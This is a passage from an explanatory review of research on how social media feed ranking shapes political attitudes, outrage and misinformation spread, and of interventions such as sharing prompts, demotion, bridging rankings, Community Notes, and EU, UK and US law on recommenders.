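| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No clear change |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12 | No clear change |
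| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | No clear change | No clear change |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. These changes are modest, but seven weeks is a short time and the treatment was a setting most X users already had.

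The results rule out a reversal close to the size of the 0.12 shift when people switched the ranked feed off. The group that started on that feed was three times as large as the other group, and its estimate for all political attitudes combined was 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04.

### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. Among people who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists. The number of liberal accounts or news outlets people followed did not change significantly.

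The researchers then examined these people's chronological feeds at the end of the study, where any difference had to come from the accounts they followed. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed. This estimate comes from a small group, since only 599 participants recorded their feeds at the end and most of them had started on the ranked feed.

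Suppose Cleo discovers an activist who posts about the water company through her ranked feed, and she follows him. If she later switches to the chronological feed, his posts will still appear there. An experiment that turns the ranking off after she has followed him will find little change in her views, even if the ranking helped to form them. Most people in the Meta study had presumably used ranked feeds for years. In the one test they share, both studies found that switching the ranking off had no clear effect on attitudes.

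This is a plausible way to reconcile them, but neither study establishes it. No group in the X experiment had the ranking switched on and then off again. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) therefore overstates the finding when it reports that the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed". The researchers infer persistence from people who started on the ranked feed and kept their follow lists when they left it.

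Those people may also differ from the ones who chose the chronological feed. Chronological users were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 were also different platforms with different owners. In addition, Guess and colleagues never measured the effect of switching the ranking on.

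Gauthier and colleagues give several other caveats. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. Compliance was about 85%, mostly based on self-reports. X could have changed its ranking during the study without announcing it. The participants were also active users, and irregular users would probably be less affected. Even so, the experiment shows that a ranked feed can shift opinions.

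### Moving hostile posts up or down

Neither switch affected how people felt about the other party, but a more targeted experiment did. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left X's ranking in place and changed the position of one kind of post.

The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. Each time someone opened the For You feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which checked every political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. The model flagged posts with at least four of the eight, which made up about a tenth of what people saw. Participants used the feed as usual for three days. For the next seven days, one experiment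 moved flagged posts far down the feed and the other inserted extra ones. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds the extension left in their original order.

Participants rated the opposing party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The plausible ranges are 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first effect and 0.2 to 4.8 for the second, so both could be very small. But feelings moved in opposite directions in two separate experiments, as the researchers had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Most participants said they hadn't noticed an effect on their experience of X, which means few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

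Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. That national trend is slow, at well under one degree a year. The comparison also makes the effect sound more durable than the experiment showed, because the researchers took their last measurement the day after it ended. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not when the researchers asked them afterwards about the whole week.

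The versions of the study differ on engagement. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In the published version, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. That result is consistent with the earlier experiment that hid toxic posts.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, outside expert Daniel Gayo Avello considers the study excellent but notes that it included only people who used X in a browser and were willing to have their feeds altered. Another outside expert, Walter Quattrociocchi, suggests that earlier experiments found nothing because they changed how much people saw from each political side, whereas this one changed how much animosity they saw.

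The size of the change probably matters too. Pushing hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91%. Switching from a ranked to a chronological feed reduces exposure much less. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, hostility was about 17% less common among political tweets in the chronological feed. If feelings change in proportion to exposure, a 17% cut would warm them by only about 0.4 degrees, which Gauthier and colleagues probably could not have detected. The two studies measured hostility differently, so this estimate is rough.

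In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a longer test, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for up to six months around the 2024 election. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees, and reduced a broader index of polarization by a very small 0.03 standard deviations. The effect doesn't seem to grow much with time, although these rankings differed from Piccardi's and worked only on computers, leaving phone feeds unchanged.

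### Learning to post outrage

A feed can also change what people write. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes and shares teach people to express outrage. The researchers used software to identify outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People who had received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage later.

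A growing scandal could also produce that pattern, because outraged tweets would get more likes today and people would have more to be outraged about tomorrow. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, with 240 people in total, in which they controlled the feedback participants received in a simulated network. Rewarding outrage led people to choose it more often, which supports a causal interpretation, though in an artificial setting.

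People also learned from what others in their networks were posting. *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, from the British Psychological Society, reports that people in politically moderate networks were especially sensitive to likes and shares. In more extreme networks, where outrage is already normal, people seem to need less encouragement. If so, feedback may matter most among people who aren't yet posting much outrage.

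This evidence concerns feedback, not ranking, but ranking could strengthen the lesson by showing outraged posts to more people, who then add more likes. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a later experiment, led by William Brady, that tested a ranked feed directly. His team built its own feeds on Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 US users to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

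People with the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly. Brady concludes that engagement ranking shapes "the informational environment" more reliably than it shapes individual behaviour, at least over two months.

The Bluesky result doesn't contradict the 2021 study, because the experiment changed what participants saw but not how their own posts were ranked for others. If Ben took part and wrote an outraged post, his followers would mostly have seen it in their usual feeds, so he would have received about as many likes as before. To test whether ranking leads people to express more outrage by changing the feedback they get, researchers would have to vary how many people see each participant's posts, ideally at random,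 and then see what the participant writes next.

### Which posts people produce

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have concentrated too much on the people who see posts. His commentary describes ranking as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, so people who post learn what spreads, and the content available to everyone gradually changes. On this view, the supply of information could be seriously damaged even if findings about persuasion are mixed.

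The supply of posts can shift even if nobody changes their style. In an invented example, 50 accounts post calmly and 50 post angrily. Because the ranking gives calm posts smaller audiences, 20% of the remaining calm accounts quit each month, compared with 10% of the angry ones. After six months, about 13 calm accounts and 27 angry ones are left, so the angry share has risen from half to about two thirds.

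If Clementson is right, feed experiments understate the effects of ranking, because both groups read posts by people who have learned what succeeds in ranked feeds.

Parts of this argument have supporting evidence, such as the audits that found more hostile posts in ranked feeds, the 2021 study of rewards for outrage, and the European parties' accounts of Facebook's 2018 ranking change. But it is still a conjecture that ranking has made the overall supply of posts more false or hostile over the years. Testing it would require comparing whole platforms or communities that differ only in how they rank posts.

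There is also evidence that some people resist the incentive. In *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026) analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by US congressional candidates in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and Trump's impeachment got substantially more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly posted about the subjects voters cared about, and those who gained the most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them.

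One reason may be that the extra engagement shrank as candidates posted more about divisive subjects. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates stick to voters' priorities because they have to answer to voters. An anonymous account that earns money from views doesn't have that restraint. The study also measured what candidates talked about, not how angrily they did so, so it would count a vicious tweet about health care the same as a civil one.

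### AI-generated posts

Software that generates posts and images makes it easier to keep trying different posts until one succeeds. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein (2024) found that Facebook's feed sometimes recommended unlabelled AI images to people who didn't follow the Pages that posted them. The people running these Pages seemed to want money or attention, not political influence.

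Volume alone can produce hits. If an ordinary post has a 0.01% chance of becoming a hit, a person who posts once a day can expect one about every 27 years. An operator who uses AI to publish 100 such posts a day can expect between three and four a year. The operator can also copy whatever worked, which speeds up the selection that Clementson describes.

That calculation assumes that the chance of success stays the same as the number of posts grows. People's attention is limited, so if thousands of operators do this, each post's chance must fall, including posts written by people. Measuring how much reach AI-generated posts take from others therefore requires looking at the whole platform. Counting their views isn't enough, because some of those views would otherwise have gone to equally poor posts by people.

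### Violence and self-harm

There is less evidence about more serious outcomes, partly because they are rarer. Suppose one person in 10,000 commits an act of political violence in a given period, and a hostile feed doubles that rate. Researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stray and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 participants in total, so they could only ask about attitudes. They found no effect on support for partisan violence, which is causal evidence about survey answers but not about behavior.

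The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 illustrates the difference between documentary and causal evidence. In a draft report quoted by the campaign group Free Press, staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack found that Trump's supporters used Facebook to follow his claims of a stolen election and his calls to protest in Washington. They also concluded that Facebook's slow response to far-right extremism "helped to facilitate the attack". According to Jackson, Meta had stopped demoting voter-fraud claims on 30 November and resumed after the attack.

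These records are good evidence that people used Facebook to organise and that Meta had relaxed its rules. They don't show whether the attack would have happened anyway. Television, other websites and the president were spreading the same claims, and nobody can observe what would have happened that winter if the emergency measures had stayed in place.

Outages can bring researchers closer to a causal answer. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts became more common on Facebook, attacks increased more in towns where more people used the platform. This link disappeared during major internet and Facebook outages, which had nothing to do with local feelings about refugees. The study provides causal evidence that social media contributed to violence, but an outage removes everything at once, so the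 study can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of sharing, private groups or messages.

The best-known evidence on self-harm comes from individual cases. In 2022 a London coroner concluded that Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. Platforms had selected some of that content for her without her requesting it. An inquest can examine one person's life in more detail than a survey can, but it has no comparison group. Teenagers who are already depressed may also look for such content, so if viewing it correlates with self-harm, the causation could run in either direction.

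Researchers can't ethically show some teenagers more harmful content, but they can remove it for a random group. Even removal requires care, because in the follow-up to the toxic-content experiment, hiding toxic posts slightly worsened adults' symptoms of anxiety and depression.

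## Changing ranking or sharing and checking that it works

Platforms can limit the spread of harmful posts without deleting them by making them harder to share, ranking them lower, or adding information that changes how people respond. Each option affects a different part of a post's audience, so a change that works well on one post may have little effect on another.

### Prompts and forwarding limits

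Friction is any small obstacle between seeing a post and sharing it, such as a message asking users whether they have read the article. An accuracy prompt instead reminds people to think about whether things are true. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues asked some people to judge the accuracy of one headline before they said which others they would share. This made them better at choosing true headlines over false ones. The researchers point out that platforms can use such prompts without deciding what to censor.

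People may share different things on a platform than they say they would in a survey. When researchers showed accuracy reminders as advertisements to about 33 million Facebook users, people who had recently shared misinformation became only about 2.6% less likely to share more of it.

Twitter tried a stronger measure before the 2020 US election. Anyone who pressed the retweet button saw a box inviting them to add a comment first. Twitter reported that plain retweets fell by 23%, retweets with comments rose by 26%, and overall sharing fell by 20%. It withdrew the change that December, partly because many of the comments were a single word. The box slowed accurate posts as well as false ones, and since everyone got it at once, there was no comparison group.

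A forwarding limit restricts how many people a user can pass a message to. In April 2020, WhatsApp began limiting messages that had already passed through a long chain of forwards to one chat at a time. The company said forwards of such messages fell by 70%. This limit affects chains far more than broadcasts. It works even though WhatsApp can't read the messages, but that also means nobody knows what share of the lost forwards was false.

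### What a fifth less sharing achieves

If a prompt cuts each viewer's chance of sharing by a fifth, an R of 0.9 falls to 0.72. The mean cascade size, 1/(1 − R), then falls from 10 posts to about 3.6, a drop of 64%. The drop is larger than a fifth because preventing a share also prevents any later shares it would have led to.

Few posts start with an R of 0.9. At 0.23, the average in the billion Twitter cascades that Goel and colleagues collected, the same prompt would reduce the mean size by only 6%, from 1.30 posts to 1.23. A big first audience also weakens the effect. In Ana's case, 16 people would share the original warning instead of 20, R would fall from 0.33 to 0.27, and her cascade would shrink from 31 posts to about 23. If the audience from shares shrank in proportion and the recommender still showed the post to 8,000 strangers, her reach would fall by only about 4%, from 10,000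 to about 9,600.

In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 US election. In their simulation, a prompt that made people share 20% less reduced the total number of posts by 40.3%. The model uses the real follower counts of the people who posted and assumes that interest in a story fades, which limits how long the reduction can build up.

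Even that estimate may be optimistic. The model applies the same reduction to everyone, but a small group of people shares most of the misinformation, and they may be the least likely to respond to a prompt. People may also stop noticing prompts they see every day, or get around them by posting screenshots.

Twitter's 20% fall in total sharing implies a smaller fall in people's willingness to share, since each prevented share also prevented later ones.

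### Removing reshares from the feed

In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested a much blunter change. They removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of a random group of consenting users for three months around the 2020 US election.

Removing reshares cut political news by more than half, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, a summary from one of the universities that led the project. Content from untrustworthy sources, which made up 2.6% of feeds on average, fell by a smaller proportion, 30.6%. People in the group without reshares also knew less about the news, although Guess and colleagues are unsure how far this applies to all Facebook users. Polarization and other political attitudes didn't change significantly.

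Removing reshares reduced time spent on Facebook by only about 5%. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the comparison group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user, while the group without reshares spent 64% more. People who lost reshares didn't significantly increase their use of other platforms.

The experiment doesn't show what would happen if Facebook abolished the share button. Everyone else still had it, so publishers had just as much reason to write posts that people would share. The experiment also ran while Meta's emergency election measures were in force, when the ordinary feed had less untrustworthy content than usual.

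### Ranking some signals or sources lower

Removing a signal from the ranking formula can have little downside if the signal mostly identifies bad posts, as Facebook found when it stopped counting the "angry" emoji. Li and Gao's threshold for predicted replies might also help, but nobody has tested it on a live feed. Dropping all the signals at once has less predictable effects, since Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility but more untrustworthy content.

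Platforms can also rank particular sources lower. The experiment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. The users saw less uncivil language, but none of eight political attitudes measurably changed. According to Iyer, the posts that replaced the like-minded ones came mainly from sources with no clear leaning, not from the other side.

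In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that cut exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% for several months. They found no measurable effects on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had seen a lot of such content.

The change in what people saw was small in absolute terms. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calculates that the typical Facebook participant lost about three posts out of 250 a day. He also objects that a source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had flagged it twice. Unflagged misleading posts about COVID-19 vaccines had an estimated 46 times the total impact of flagged ones.

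These objections limit what we can conclude from the experiment about misinformation in general, but they don't undermine its finding that demoting known offenders reduces their reach. Meta can no longer demote them in the same way in the United States because it ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025.

### Asking users what they want

A platform can ask users what they value instead of inferring it from clicks. It surveys some users about particular posts, trains a model to predict how others would answer, and adds the prediction to each post's score. Facebook tested this in 2020 by asking users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The New York Times reported that demoting the posts people were likely to call bad reduced objectionable content, but users also opened Facebook less often. The company then adopted a weaker version that didn't reduce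 how often users opened Facebook.

Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by readers' stated preferences mainly filtered out attacks on the reader's own side, so it doesn't automatically make a feed less hostile.

### Favouring posts that both sides approve

One response to that problem is bridging, which favours posts that people from opposing groups approve of, instead of those with the most approval overall. Suppose 80% of the people rating two posts are Democrats and the rest are Republicans. The first post appeals to 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, so it gets 74% approval. The second appeals to 70% of each party, so it gets 70%. A simple vote would rank the first post higher, but a bridging system would rank the second higher.

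The longest independent test of such ideas is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose five rankings together slightly reduced polarization. Stray and colleagues measured this by people's feelings about the two parties and their willingness to be friends with opponents. The separate results, in standard deviations, were:

| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging language | Raised posts and comments showing curiosity, compassion or reasoning | No clear change |
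| Bridging language, less toxicity | Also lowered insults, identity attacks and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | No clear change |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | No clear change |
| Added news | Inserted news from credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

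Diverse approval, the ranking closest to the definition of bridging, did not clearly reduce polarization by itself. But all five estimates were in the same direction, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

Across the five rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The study's title describes less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", which is true of X but not of Facebook. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both rankings inserted posts from accounts users didn't follow.

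Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because it would cover phones and give politicians and journalists a reason to post more constructively. That is plausible, but people could learn to write posts that the software wrongly classifies as constructive.

### Slowing posts until someone checks them

A virality circuit breaker limits recommendations of a fast-growing post until a reviewer has checked it, but most of the posts it slows may be harmless. If 1,000 posts a day triggered it and 50 of them were false, it would also slow 950 that were not. The delay would harm breaking news most, since such news spreads fast and loses value quickly.

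In October 2020, Facebook limited the distribution of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop while waiting for fact-checkers to review it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the story had turned out not to be Russian disinformation and that the company shouldn't have demoted it.

No good public experiment has tested circuit breakers. In the simulation by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, reducing every false story's virality by 10% after four hours cut the total number of posts by 45.3%. The benefit was much smaller when the platform caught only a fifth of false stories. The 45.3% isn't comparable to the 26.4% cut from a prompt that reduced sharing by 10% from the start, because the model applies the 10% to a different quantity in each case.

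Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that platforms should combine modest measures instead of relying on an extreme version of one. In their example, a platform slows 5% of false stories after two hours, removes a fifth of those after four hours, reduces everyone's sharing by 10%, and bans prominent repeat offenders. Together these measures reduced the simulated number of posts by 53.3%, and a stricter package reduced it by 63.0%. The simulation assumes that the measures keep their separate effects when a platform combines them. It also does not measure how many accurate posts the measures would hold back.

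### Labels and Community Notes

A label gives readers a reason to doubt a post without changing its ranking. X's Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate, appear publicly only if raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Meta has adopted a similar system. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), neither company automatically lowers the ranking of a post that gets a note, so a note has to work by changing what readers do.

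X's system is another form of bridging. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives its central formula:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for people approving notes that suit their politics. The note's helpfulness score is what remains after adjusting for that and for generous raters, and it must reach 0.40. The system also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, as if each note began with about nine ratings of zero. If a note's adjusted ratings average 0.6, it scores 0.32 after ten ratings and fails, but 0.41 after twenty and passes.

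This protects against publishing a note on the judgment of a few people, but it causes delays. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to research that Laprevotte cites. Among the unpublished notes that met every other main requirement, about a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like those they already had. But 44% of the older notes in this position got no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

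*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* measures what happens to a post after a note appears on it. The researchers followed 40,078 posts from 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. They compared each noted post with a "synthetic control", a combination of posts without public notes that had grown in the same way until the note appeared. Over the following 48 hours, notes reduced new reposts by 46.1%, new likes by 44.1% and new views by 13.5%.

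Most of the spread had already happened by then. Counting from when each post appeared, notes reduced reposts by 11.6% and views by only 5.5%. Speed made a great difference:

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

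Posts with notes also had shorter chains of sharing than controls whose cascades grew by the same amount. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* suggests that a note influences the followers of the person who posted less than it influences people further away in the network, who may be less loyal to that person or share fewer of their beliefs.

Other results look contradictory. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one analysis in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, and another in which the same researchers found no effect on engagement with misinformation. The two analyses may have measured different things. A note can greatly reduce further sharing of the post it appears on, while the programme as a whole has little effect because most misleading posts get a note late or never.

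X has tried to speed up Community Notes by using AI to write notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown publicly in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers. People still rate the notes, so faster writing removes only part of the delay. The researchers did not measure whether the extra notes reduced the spread of misleading posts.

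Notes also prompt angrier replies, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*. In the 2023 data, notes that arrived after more than 47 hours increased later views by 13.6% and later replies by 27.0%, apparently by drawing attention to posts that people had stopped reading. Since X's formula rewards predicted replies, a note that starts an argument could conceivably help a post's ranking.

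### Why a test on a few users can mislead

Platforms usually test a change by giving it to a small random group of users. Suppose 1% of users get the prompt that reduces sharing by a fifth. Average R falls only from 0.9 to 0.898, so posts spread almost as before, and people with and without the prompt see about the same number of them. The test will correctly show a fifth fewer shares from people who got the prompt. But if the platform gives the prompt to everyone, R falls to 0.72 and the average number of shares per post falls by 71%, from 9 to about 2.6.

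X's own test of Community Notes has this limitation. It found that people who could see notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. Those figures measure individual decisions, and the effect on total spread could be much larger.

A small test can also make a change look better than it is. If a platform favours constructive language for 1% of users, publishers won't bother to adapt. Once it does so for everyone, they may learn which phrases raise a post's ranking.

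To detect effects that pass between users, a platform can randomly assign whole countries, regions or closely connected communities. This makes the estimates less precise, because a trial in 40 regions has only 40 independent units, even if 100 million people live in them. Posts also cross regional borders, especially when a recommender shows them to strangers.

A platform could also randomize posts instead of people, by slowing half of its fast-growing posts and following the whole cascade of every post in both halves. But posts compete for attention, so some of the views the slowed posts lose will go to the others. The difference between the two halves would then exaggerate the overall benefit of slowing posts.

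Outside researchers rarely have either option. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains that they can reorder feeds with a browser extension. This lets them test changes that a platform would never try, but only on the volunteers who install the extension.

Whoever runs the trial should choose the main outcome before seeing the results. If a change has no effect on ten independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Stray and colleagues registered their ten main outcomes in advance and reported that three changed, so readers can judge those three results against the other seven.

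The outcome a trial measures should also match its purpose. A platform that wants fewer people to see false health claims should count the people who see any such claim, not the views lost by the posts it demoted. If demoted posts lose 100 views and other false posts gain 40 in their place, the net reduction is 60 views. The trial should also measure how much reach accurate posts lose and how much time people spend on rival sites, since hiding toxic posts sent some users there.

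### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

An experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform shows why trials need a long follow-up. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each of them had been shown one.

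In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and learned this from their reactions to the campaign's reminders. It then showed them more celebrity entertainment, and more games, anime and sport, which appealed to similar viewers. As this explanation predicts, recommendations shifted most towards the categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign.

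The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign increased use, but why it did so is less certain. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only about 1.5% of its usual level during the campaign. Yet the estimates imply that, among people who saw a reminder because of the boost, late-night use nearly doubled. That is a large effect to attribute to one video of under 30 seconds and a slightly different feed, and the researchers couldn't observe what the recommender had learned.

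The recommender also learns from all users together, so the campaign may have changed what the comparison group saw. If so, the true effect would be larger than the measured one. The experiment tested only promoting videos, but the same difficulty could arise when demoting harmful ones. A recommender that shows fewer posts of one kind gets less information about who wants them.

### What the law requires

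The European Union regulates recommenders most directly. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count more than others. Platforms that offer several feeds must let users switch between them easily. Small companies are exempt.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, only the largest services must assess and reduce risks and offer a feed without profiling. Article 34 requires them to repeat the assessment at least once a year and before major changes. Under Article 35, their measures against the risks must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and can include testing and changing the recommender. Article 38 requires a feed without profiling for each recommender, which can be chronological or, for example, a list of the most popular posts. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual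 turnover.

Ana's warning is probably legal, so the Act doesn't require a platform to remove it. But if false health claims regularly spread through the feed, the platform would have to consider and respond to that risk.

Enforcement against ranking itself has been slow. X's fine in December 2025 concerned verification badges, advertising records and access to data rather than ranking. In January 2026 the European Commission extended its investigation of X to the risks of its recommender, including the move to a system based on Grok. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, and said the company might have to change its recommender and add effective screen-time breaks, including at night. The sleep-reminder experiment suggests that such breaks may not work as intended.

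Private groups can also go to court. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users an easily accessible feed that does not use profiling and stays selected when they reopen the app.

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act focuses on illegal content and on children. Under codes from Ofcom, the regulator, services with risky recommenders should keep material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and give violent or hateful material less prominence there. Companies can use other measures that protect users well enough. Ofcom also expects some services that test changes to their recommenders to record whether each change exposes people to more illegal content. The Act mostly doesn't cover adults' exposure to legal falsehoods, so it would do little about Ana's honest mistake.

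The United States has no comparable federal duty. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts disagree about whether this protection covers recommendations. The Supreme Court left the question open in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. The judges treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. In 2025 another appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit that blamed Facebook's ranking for radicalising the gunman who killed nine people at a Charleston church.

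Even when Section 230 doesn't protect a platform, the person suing still has to prove that the platform broke a law. Some plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by suing over features such as endless scrolling instead of over posts, and judges in California have let such claims go to trial.

The First Amendment limits what legislators can do about ranking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to include and how to order them. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A law requiring platforms to demote false posts would therefore face serious constitutional objections, partly because the First Amendment protects many false statements. Laws about how feeds work are more likely to survive a legal challenge. In 2025 an appeals court let California enforce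 most of a law restricting personalised feeds for minors while a lawsuit against it continued.

### The free-expression objection

Demotion can silence people without their knowing it. They can see when a post has been deleted, but if it is demoted they may conclude that nobody was interested. Reviewers make mistakes, official advice sometimes turns out to be wrong, and a government that can't ban a post may quietly press a company to demote it. On a platform that relies on recommendations, demotion can also come close to removal. Ana would have lost 8,000 of her 10,000 viewers without recommendations.

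Defenders of demotion reply that a ranked feed has to put something first. A formula that rewards replies already pushes calm posts down, and nobody notifies their authors. On this view, Ana's right to publish her warning doesn't entitle her to have software show it to strangers.

That answers the claim that any change in ranking is censorship, but it doesn't justify demoting a particular post because someone thinks it is false. Such decisions need safeguards. When a platform demotes a post for being illegal or breaking its rules, the Digital Services Act generally requires it to tell the author why and offer a way to complain.

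Measures that apply to every post, such as prompts and forwarding limits, do not require anyone to decide what is true. But they also hold back accurate posts, as the loss of political news in the reshare experiment showed. A forwarding limit that slowed Ana's warning would also slow the water company's correction.
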